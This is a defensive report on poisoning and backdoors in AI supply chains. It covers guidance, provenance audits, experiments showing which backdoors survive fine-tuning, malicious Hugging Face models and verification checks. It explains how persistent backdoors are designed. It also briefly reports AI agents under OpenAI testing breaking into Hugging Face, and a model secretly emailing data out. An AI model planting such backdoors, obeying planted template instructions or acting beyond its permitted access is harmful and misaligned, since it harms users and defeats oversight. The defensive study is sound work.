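Missing dates or account names make a search harder, but the team will notice that they are missing. It may not notice that it lacks a supplier's list of sources or a record of which other models a model was derived from, and could finish the search believing it had found everything. A drill should therefore include at least one purchased dataset and one model trained on another model's output.

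Tracing identifies which models were exposed to the poison, but not which ones learned from it. It also requires someone to discover that the source is hostile. Working back from a strange answer to the samples that caused it is much harder, and Banerjee and Aarne list a version of this as an open research problem.

### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA published its guidance on 22 May 2025 with the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

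The guidance covers three areas of risk. The first is the data supply chain, which is everything an organisation takes from others, including datasets and pretrained models. The second is maliciously modified data, which includes poisoning. The third is data drift, a change over time in a model's inputs so that they no longer resemble its training data. Drift is normal, but people can confuse its effects with those of an attack.

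The ten recommended steps are:

1. Use reliable sources and track provenance.
2. Verify that data stays intact in storage and transport.
3. Sign datasets and every later revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy.
9. Delete data securely.
10. Keep repeating the risk assessment.

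The ten steps are not equally useful against poisoning. Encryption, privacy techniques and secure deletion mostly keep data secret, while the first three steps and access control do most to protect what a model learns. A supplier that follows seven of the ten may have skipped the ones that matter most against poisoning, so a buyer should ask which steps it follows.

The NSA also suggests requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products are free from known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromised data, a supplier that never checked for any could honestly sign.

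Adding clean data to outnumber poisoned samples, as the guidance suggests, does little against backdoors. The 250-document experiments showed this later that year.

### What audits of datasets have found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts, has tried to reconstruct the history of widely used public datasets. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning. More than 70% had no licence specified on GitHub or Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing datasets. Of the Hugging Face licences checked, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen.

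These audits of licences and sources show how easily information about a dataset gets lost, though they didn't examine poisoning, and a missing licence is no sign of an attack. People combine and repackage datasets, often several times, and may not pass on the details. Mahari and colleagues say this happens because proper attribution takes a lot of work at this scale and naming sources can attract copyright claims. They reduced the share of datasets without a recorded licence from over 72% to 30% by searching papers and websites, so much of the missing information was available elsewhere.

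A larger audit the next year, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with the restrictions set by its sources. The model most often credited with writing machine-generated data, in 15% of such datasets, was ChatGPT with no version given. A buyer can't tell from such a record whether that model shares a base with the buyer's own model.

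Information about models' training data is getting scarcer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models whose developers disclosed their training data made up 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that major developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and that training data was among the most opaque subjects. Part of the fall in scores may be due to new questions and newly included companies.

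The software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, is a partial template for fixing this. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) finds no widely adopted equivalent for the code that language models train on, and no general requirement to check that code for malicious content.

### What practitioners report

In 2020, Kumar and co-workers interviewed 28 organisations and found that most of their machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems, according to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a study of 72 participants, which found that practitioners put functionality first and had little awareness of security threats.

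In their own survey of 12 professionals, Kakkad and colleagues found that those with education or work experience in security were more likely to be concerned about such attacks, while experience in machine learning showed no statistically significant link. The sample is too small to establish that machine-learning experience makes no difference. But the result fits ENISA's concern that data scientists may never have learned about poisoning, and is a reason to involve both security staff and data scientists in the tracing drill.

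Responsibility is also often unclear. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain whose organisations already relied on AI. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to trust blindly that outside suppliers followed the rules. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve, which is a reason not to rely on a supplier's certificate alone. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so these numbers are not estimates for industry as a whole.

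Much larger surveys come from companies that sell security products. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports on a poll commissioned by ISMS.online, which sells a compliance platform. In it, 26% of 3,001 security managers in Britain and the US said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning. That figure needs caution because it is surprisingly high for an attack that is hard to detect and has few documented cases. Respondents may have counted failed attempts, or data that was merely bad. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, applies the managers' answers to firms in general, which a poll like this can't support.

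In a 2026 survey by the security company Darktrace, exposure of sensitive data was a top concern for 61% of respondents, compared with 34% for threats to the model itself, such as poisoning. This difference may help explain why organisations put more effort into keeping data secret than into recording how it changes.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires suitable governance of training, validation and test data. This includes where the data came from and how the developer collected it and prepared it (for example, by labelling or cleaning). Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would stop them complying with the Act. The records the article calls for are largely those a tracing drill needs, although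 it doesn't mention poisoning.

Article 15 does mention poisoning explicitly. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must, "where appropriate", have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data or pretrained components. Neither article prescribes checksums, signatures or append-only logs, so developers will have to justify their own choice of controls.

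These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not delay the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models.

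A company that will need to show in 2027 where its data came from should start recording each source now, because the history of data collected today may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Whether full provenance is possible at web scale

Critics of these demands can fairly say that nobody can document the whole web. The NSA largely concedes this, calling the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until some system of trust exists. Recording the whole training process is also hard. Banerjee and Aarne expect that saving the model's state and data at every training step would create major storage problems.

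Simple records provide most of the benefit of tracking where data came from. A developer can't vouch for the author of every page, but it can record each page's address, download time and checksum. At about 200 bytes per page, records for 5 billion pages, the upper estimate for a month of Common Crawl, would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. If a website later turns out to be hostile, the developer can at least find every page it took from there.

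Saving the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 100,000 training steps, at two bytes per parameter, would take 1.4 million gigabytes. Recording only which 1,000 samples the model saw at each step, at eight bytes per sample, would take less than one gigabyte. With that record and occasional saved copies of the model, the developer could go back to the last copy made before the first poisoned sample and resume training from there. This helps most when the poisoned source entered training late. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the data, the first will typically appear within the first 0.5% of training, and the developer will have to start almost from the beginning.

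Software can also do much of the paperwork. Mahari and colleagues built a tool that generates a summary of sources and licences for any combination of the datasets they audited. The tool can only summarise information that someone has already found, and for this audit experts spent a long time finding it. Recording the source when the data is downloaded avoids most of that work, and a crawler already has the address and the time.

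## Building on a pretrained model: what survives fine-tuning

A company can keep complete records of its own conversations and manuals and still know very little about what its chatbot learned from, because someone else trained the base model. Companies can rarely train their own from scratch. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 conversations of about 500 tokens each uses 25 million tokens. Pretraining the same model at 20 tokens per parameter uses 140 billion, about 5,600 times as many, and the computation required rises roughly in proportion.

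The company also inherits whatever the base model learned from those tokens. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, notes that organisations reusing a model can often see little or none of its original training data. Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes overwrites any poison, and a simple linear model helps to explain when.

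### Why a trigger can outlast clean training

Take a spam filter that adds up a weight for each word in a mail. Let x list the words, with 1 for each word the mail contains and 0 for every other word, and let w be the list of weights. The score w·x is then the sum of the weights of the words present. The team wants a score near +1 for legitimate mail and near −1 for spam. If yᵢ is the right answer for mail i, one step of fine-tuning on n mails is

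w ← w − η · (1/n) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. The part in brackets is a single number, the filter's error on mail i. Each update is therefore a weighted sum of the fine-tuning mails, and it can change a word's weight only if some of those mails contain the word.

Suppose an attacker has given an invented word a weight of +3 in the base model. None of the company's emails contain the word, so its weight stays at +3 however many fine-tuning steps the company runs. If the other words in a spam email add up to −1, adding the invented word raises the score to +2, and the email gets through.

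The same reasoning applies to combinations of features. If a direction u satisfies u·xᵢ = 0 for every fine-tuning input xᵢ, fine-tuning never changes u·w. A trigger can therefore consist of words that appear in the fine-tuning data. If "kind" and "regards" always appear together in the company's mail, fine-tuning changes both weights equally and preserves any difference between them. That difference then affects messages that contain only one of the two words.

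Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves a model's response to most input directions unchanged. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so it can vary in that many independent directions. A hospital's 2,000 X-rays span at most 2,000 of them, so a linear model fine-tuned on those X-rays would keep its pretrained response to at least 48,176 others.

A trigger's weight does shrink if the trigger sometimes appears in ordinary inputs, or if the team uses weight decay, a common setting that reduces every weight slightly at each step. Suppose the word appears in a fraction p of the mails, and the filter would get those mails right without it. If λ is the strength of the weight decay, the word's weight c after T steps is, on average, about

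c_T = c₀ · (1 − η(p + λ))^T

Longer training helps only if p or λ is above zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, no weight decay and the word in one of every 1,000 mails, the weight halves after about 6,900 steps. If the word appears in one of every 100,000 mails, the weight takes about 690,000 steps to halve.

Fine-tuning can also stop a weak trigger from working without changing its weight. Suppose a trigger adds 0.7 to a spam email's score, raising it from −0.4 to +0.3 and letting it through the filter. If fine-tuning on the company's data lowers the email's score without the trigger to −1, the trigger raises it only to −0.3, and the filter blocks the email.

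In a neural network, the update to each layer's weights is also computed from that layer's inputs. But the trigger's signal mixes with ordinary signals as it passes through the network, so fine-tuning usually disturbs its effect somewhat. Developers often freeze some layers (exclude them from further training) to save computation or preserve useful skills. A frozen layer responds to the trigger exactly as before, provided the layers below it are also frozen.

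### From American road signs to Swedish ones

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested whether an early image backdoor would survive retraining. They trained a model to recognise American road signs but misclassify any sign with a small sticker on it. One such model got only 1.3% of the stickered signs right. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they froze the lower layers, which detect visual features, and retrained the top layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with a base model that had no backdoor.

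| Base model | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Poisoned | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. A developer comparing the two models on ordinary signs would have chosen the poisoned one.

The units in the frozen layers that had responded only to the sticker still did so in the Swedish model. The linear argument may explain why the result was a general loss of accuracy. Clean Swedish signs rarely activated those units, so training would have left the new connections from those units close to their random starting values. When the researchers made the units' signal 20 times as strong, accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs, but also to 68.3% on ordinary signs. An attacker who strengthens a backdoor this way risks making the model look worse than its competitors.

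### Rare words in language models

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) studied the same problem in BERT, an early Google language model. They used rare strings of letters as triggers because they expected fine-tuning to overwrite the effect of a common word. They altered the model so that, after someone else fine-tuned it as a classifier, these strings would still push it towards a chosen answer.

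After standard fine-tuning on film reviews, the model classified every negative review containing a trigger as positive. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.3%, against 92.9% for an unpoisoned model. Adding slight weight decay didn't weaken the backdoor. This is consistent with the weight-decay formula, which predicts that 10,000 steps at the learning rate and decay used would shrink a weight by only 0.0002% if nothing else changed it.

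Raising the learning rate to two and a half times its usual value cut the attack success rate from 100% to 65%, and clean accuracy fell to 90.1%. The linear model doesn't predict this drop. In a deep network, larger updates probably do more damage to the layers that the trigger shares with ordinary words. But this defense is unreliable. On a second task, detecting offensive posts, one attack still succeeded every time with the higher learning rate and smaller batches.

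Spam was the hardest task to attack. Even with standard fine-tuning, the version of the attack that kept clean performance nearly intact succeeded only about 58% of the time. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such strong clues that a trigger can't easily outweigh them.

These attackers knew what task the victim would train for. *BadPre* (2021) did without that knowledge by training BERT to produce wrong internal representations whenever a rare trigger appeared. It then fine-tuned this one poisoned model for ten language tasks. Scores on clean text mostly fell by less than 1%, though one task lost 7.7%. With a trigger present, scores fell by roughly 20% to 100%. Accuracy on film reviews dropped from 92% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

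A second version of the poison, which replaced words with their opposites, didn't carry over to the new tasks at all. *BadPre* suggests this is because opposites appear in similar contexts, so training on them may barely change how the model represents a sentence. To carry over, poison evidently has to change something the new task relies on.

### From a raw model to an assistant

Turning a pretrained language model into a chatbot involves broader training than fitting a classifier. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison survives this training. They pretrained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They planted a different behaviour in each set of models, then fine-tuned the models on clean sample answers and, using DPO, on clean preference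 data.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Appeared on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | In models above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than a known handwritten attack on clean models |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

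The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The failure of the third behaviour fits the idea of overlap, because the clean data included harmful requests with safe answers, which trained the model directly against what the attacker wanted. Even after this training, the trigger still often made the model's text break down.

Zhang and colleagues count any measurable difference from a clean model as survival. By that definition, the effect of the planted web comments might have survived fine-tuning, even though it fell from 19 points to 2.6.

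They also note that their models were trained on only 5% of the data used for the full version of the same design. Their result on harmful requests differs from that of *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and co-workers in which backdoors withstood safety training. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which may have made them stronger.

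*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the test to models that issue computer commands. One design of poisoned text planted a backdoor that survived all three stages of clean training (sample answers, DPO and reinforcement learning). The backdoor survived in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and was stronger in the larger one. Without the trigger, the harmful command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. Another design left a much weaker backdoor, so the way an attacker writes the poisoned text affects how long the backdoor lasts.

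The same experiments show why a company should test its finished chatbot as well as the base model. Attack success was low straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which the backdoor worked. A company could therefore test its base model, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data.

### Which kinds of poison fade

In other experiments, clean training weakened or disabled a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers poisoned up to 2% of the sample answers used to fine-tune a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Clean DPO training then deactivated the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor in Pythia slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poison. One backdoor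 faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so an early drop is weak evidence that a backdoor will disappear.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can leave a backdoor partly intact. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the length of the input and makes a model reveal its standing instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model built on a clean base, so a developer checking only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

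*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of backdoors that fade with ones that don't. The researchers planted backdoors in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean data for the task the attacker had poisoned, which used film reviews. The success rate of a simple backdoor fell from 100% to 70% in the smallest model, from 87% to 4% in the next and from 46% to zero in the largest. A backdoor designed to persist still worked 100% of the time in all three, and at least 99% of the time after further training on mathematics and programming.

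Kurita and colleagues had already described the principle that makes this possible. If g_p is the gradient of the poison's loss and g_c that of the clean loss, one small step of clean training changes the poison's loss by about

−η (g_p · g_c)

When the product is zero, clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged, as with the invented word in the spam filter. Clean training weakens the backdoor when the product is negative and strengthens it when the product is positive. An attacker who controls the base model can look for a trigger that makes the product positive.

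Cui and colleagues also varied how they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming, and measured what happened to the persistent backdoor.

| Method of fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Accuracy on film reviews | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every parameter | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| Update every parameter and mix in clean film reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
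| Freeze part of the model | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

Both methods of preserving the model's old skill also preserved the backdoor, because the attacker had tied the backdoor to that skill. Updating the whole model on new tasks weakened the backdoor but made the model noticeably worse at film reviews.

An attacker can also plant the backdoor in parts of a model that fine-tuning barely changes. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) did this with models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack succeeded in 79.8% of trials on real-world tasks and 95.3% of trials in one simulator, where an earlier method succeeded in 31.7%.

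These results suggest that fine-tuning is a reasonable defence against crude poison, especially when the clean data covers the same subject or the opposite behaviour, but a poor one against an attacker who prepared the base model for reuse. Most of the experiments used models with no more than 7 billion parameters, and their results on the effect of size are mixed. Cui's simple backdoor nearly vanished from the two larger models, while the backdoor that issued commands grew stronger with scale. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a large model is either safer or more dangerous in this respect.

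### Adapters, merged models and combined parts

Many teams now fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the base model stays frozen. This takes far fewer computing resources than updating every parameter, but any backdoor in the base model's weights remains there. The adapter could in principle cancel the backdoor's effect, but clean examples without the trigger don't specifically train it to do so.

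Attackers can also use adapters. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) used one to strengthen an existing backdoor in a software-writing model so that the backdoor would better withstand later clean training. A team that downloads an adapter should therefore examine it as carefully as it would a whole model.

Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, to combine their abilities without further training. The spam filter roughly shows what happens to a backdoor. Averaging a filter that gives the trigger +3 with one that gives it 0 produces +1.5, which may still be enough to let spam through. If all the filters came from the same poisoned base and clean fine-tuning didn't change the trigger's weight, the average is still +3, no matter how many are merged. Deep networks don't average this neatly, but a team should count how many separate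 base models went into a merged model before relying on merging to weaken a backdoor.

Models that handle both pictures and text often contain an image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers for the language model to read. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that controlled the whole system's output by poisoning only the encoder. The paper also warns about signals that are harmless alone but harmful together, including a backdoor that needs one trigger in the picture and another in the text. Tests that vary only the picture or only the text would miss it.

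The ordinary files around a model can create a similar problem. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) showed that an attacker could split a hidden behaviour between a settings file and the code that reads it, which prepares the model's prompts and processes its answers. The behaviour appeared only when a system loaded both, so inspecting either file separately could miss it. The attack worked on 15 language and vision-language systems without any change to the models or their training data.

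This isn't poisoning in the usual sense, but the user likewise gets an answer that someone has secretly altered. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because the fault is outside the model. Arif and colleagues recommend protecting the code and settings as carefully as the model's weights, and checking them while the system is running. A team should also approve and test the exact combination of files it will use, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

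### What a developer can do about the base model

Training from scratch removes the risk that someone tampered with the base model, but a company pretraining its own chatbot would still need billions of tokens of text, some of which could be poisoned. Training from scratch makes more sense for a small, specialised model that can learn from data the company already controls.

For most teams, a base model with documented training data is a better choice, such as OLMo, an open language model trained on the public Dolma collection. The company can search such a collection for pages from a hostile website, which it couldn't do with a closed model. But it has fewer models to choose from, and the one it picks may perform worse on its task. Public data can still contain poison, and the company also needs evidence that the model it downloaded was trained on that data.

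Heavier fine-tuning means updating every layer, using a higher learning rate or training for longer. It takes more computing and can damage skills the company wants to keep. In the experiments described here, it reduced the success rate of two strong backdoors from 100% to about two-thirds, while accuracy fell by 2 points in one case and roughly 14 in the other. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly would still succeed quickly. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor without harming a model's normal performance an unsolved problem.

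A company can test what its own fine-tuning would remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors during pretraining and check which ones remain at the end. On a smaller scale, a company could teach a spare copy of its base model to answer a made-up word with a fixed, harmless phrase, then run its usual fine-tuning. If the word still triggers the phrase, the fine-tuning can't remove even a simple backdoor. If it doesn't, a backdoor designed to persist might still survive, so the company should keep its other precautions and delete the test copy.

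## Checking where a downloaded model came from

A company can measure how well its fine-tuning removes a simple backdoor, but it is better off starting from a base model that nobody has tampered with. To judge that, it needs to know who made the file and whether anyone has changed it since.

Most teams download base models from a public hub, a website where anyone with an account can publish a model and anyone can copy it. The best known is Hugging Face, which held 3,273,389 public model repositories when Düzgün scanned them all in November (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). A repository is a folder that contains a model's weights, settings files and sometimes program code.

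A repository's address combines an account name with a model name. It shows which account uploaded the files, but not who runs that account, and uploaders can name their models after anyone else's. The download count is the number of times people and programs have requested the files, whether or not anyone checked them. The uploader writes the description page and can copy it from a genuine model.

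An attacker can use a model hub to deliver a file that runs hostile code, pass off a model under a trusted name, or distribute poisoned weights in a harmless-looking file. A check that catches one of these attacks often misses the others.

### Files that run code when someone loads them

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file, and they can include any command the user has permission to run. An attacker can add such a command without changing the weights, so the model works normally while the attacker steals passwords.

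*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) reports that researchers found about a hundred models with hostile code on Hugging Face in February 2024. The security company JFrog counted 400 such models among more than a million, according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*.

A safer format for the weights doesn't help if the repository also supplies code. On 24 November 2026, a new account published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The model's settings file pointed to the attacker's Python programs. Anyone who turned on the option to trust such code when loading the model would have run a password stealer before the software read any weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog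 found no sign of a real victim. But Hugging Face had given no warning about a second fake, which contained no weights.

Switching that option off is sensible, but the loading software can also have flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in a widely used Hugging Face library, any of which let a malicious repository run code on the machine that loaded it. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had reported another flaw the month before.

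Düzgün's scan found a different method. GGUF, a popular format for running chatbots on personal computers, stores weights without executable instructions, but it also stores a chat template, a short script that arranges each message in the layout the model expects. In two models from one account, someone had added a Windows remote-control program after the weights, where the loading software does not read. The program did nothing until 26 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how a template update then made the models begin every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. Three models from another account had templates containing instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

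The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title is a count of downloads. Of the 2,428 downloads, 1,946 were of the two models with the attached program. The scan took place a day after the update that added the instruction to start the program, so most people who downloaded those models probably have a copy that contains the program but not the instruction.

### Familiar names that belong to strangers

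*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, October 2026) reports mass imitation of Qwen2, a family of open models from Alibaba, on Hugging Face. One of the most popular fakes contained no model, and people who tried to run it mined cryptocurrency for the attacker instead. Because a fake can become popular, a high download count is not a good reason to trust a model.

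Reading a model's address carefully can catch most imitations, but not an address that someone else has taken over. If a developer deletes or renames its account, another person may be able to register the old name and upload a different model at the same address, much as someone can register an expired web domain. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this with abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still pointed to.

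The danger is greatest for software that fetches a model by name every time it starts. A team can avoid it by keeping its own copy, or by requesting one exact revision, identified by a code computed from its contents. A new owner of the name can't supply different files under that code, so the download fails, which prompts someone to investigate.

### Clean files with poisoned weights

A model can also misbehave because of what it learned, even if its file format is safe and it really came from the account it appears to come from. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from hostile code in a model file, because malware scanners look for code and poisoned weights are only numbers.

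In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear reported on X that poisoning an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, had taken about an hour and cost less than $100. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), Paxton-Fear is a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate at Semgrep. Semgrep sells tools for finding security flaws in code, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

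Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned the model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when told to go back to the old one. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, even for new requests and in subject areas the examples hadn't covered. Larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

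Ten samples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5, but the tasks differ. Someone who publishes a model controls all of its final training, so an attacker can choose whether to include any clean samples alongside the poisoned ones. The flaw also seems to have appeared without a trigger, which makes it easier to plant than a backdoor but also easier to find, because an ordinary review of the code the model writes could reveal it. Antipov's article gives neither the model's name nor a success rate. The demonstration is good evidence that tampering takes little effort, but weaker evidence that it would go unnoticed.

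*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a similar experiment with a real backdoor. One person altered five open-weight models using a single GPU, the type of processor used for training. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours per model. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the altered models inserted malicious code every time, but they behaved normally in every other test.

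An attacker may not have to train the model. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing a handful of a model's inactive neurons. The consequences are worse if the model can act on its own. Antipov describes a demonstration by David Kaplan, of the security company Origin, in which a model working on drug development secretly sent data out through its email tool. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands, so a model that contains no hostile file can still cause the same damage as one.

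People already download altered weights in large numbers. The most popular kind is the "abliterated" model, which someone has changed so that it no longer refuses requests. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company ProjectDiscovery's warning that any such edit could include a backdoor, and that existing checks would almost certainly miss it.

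Someone who has both the original and the altered weights can at least check how much changed. In its basic form, abliteration finds a direction r in the model's internal signals that goes with refusing, and removes it from each weight matrix W that feeds those signals:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Every column of the difference W′ − W is therefore a multiple of r. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the edit consists of the 4,096 numbers in r and one multiplier for each column, instead of 16.8 million unrelated changes. If the differences fit this pattern throughout, the uploader changed nothing else in the weights. If they don't, the reason may be innocent, since some uploaders also fine-tune the edited model or round its weights to save space, but the uploader should be able to explain it.

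Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* reports that, as of July 2026, there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. It also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. The attacks that Düzgün found in November used the template and extra data in the file, which a scanner can inspect.

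### What each check proves

In March 2026, security agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on these risks, which NCSC-NZ published in full as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It revises and expands an earlier Australian publication, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes. The agencies advise organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted and to keep a registry of the exact model versions they have tested and approved. The guidance describes most of the checks below, and the quick ones are worth doing first.

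The team should first check who published the model. It can follow the link to the hub from the developer's own website, instead of searching the hub for a familiar name. This establishes that the developer recognises the account, but doesn't rule out a stolen password or poison in the developer's training data. The agencies call choosing a reputable source simple and effective, though they say it does not remove all risk.

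Next, the team should choose a file format that holds only weights. Such formats prevent the pickle attack, and the agencies say they rarely have significant drawbacks. The team should also refuse code supplied by the repository, update its loading software and open new models on an isolated machine first. In a GGUF file, the chat template is ordinary text that someone can read. The start of the file lists every block of weights, so a program can calculate where the last one ends and flag anything after it. These steps don't show how the weights will make the model behave.

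A matching checksum proves that the team's copy is identical to the file the checksum was computed from. If both came from the hub, an intruder there could have replaced both. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident the evaluator METR investigated in August. The break-in does not prove that anyone altered a stored model, but a user who had recorded a file's checksum beforehand could check whether that file had changed. Checksums also prevent silent updates. A team that had approved one of the models with the attached Windows program in October, and fetched only that version, would not have received the November template, though it would still have had the program on its disk.

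A digital signature ties the checksum to the publisher, and an attacker who breaks into the hub can't forge it without the publisher's secret key. The team needs to get the matching public key from somewhere other than the repository, or it may be verifying the attacker's signature with the attacker's key.

A valid signature does not show that the training was clean. An attacker can sign a model they poisoned, and a developer can sign a model without knowing that it was trained on poisoned web pages.

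A developer can also sign a statement of how it trained the model, but outsiders can't easily check that the statement is true. They can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing checksums. The agencies recommend such reproducible builds for models as well, but Cesarano and Monperrus object that nobody can reproduce trained weights exactly.

One reason is that computers round numbers, and processors working in parallel may add them in a different order each time. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Such differences build up over billions of operations, and a single changed digit produces a completely different checksum. An honest repetition of the training would therefore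 fail the comparison. The alternative, comparing how the two models behave, can miss a rare trigger.

A model's bill of materials should list the base model, the datasets, any adapters and the software used, with the version of each. The list shows only what the supplier says it used, but it helps with tracing if a component turns out to be malicious. Trend Micro considers such lists and code-scanning tools poorly suited to finding backdoors in the weights.

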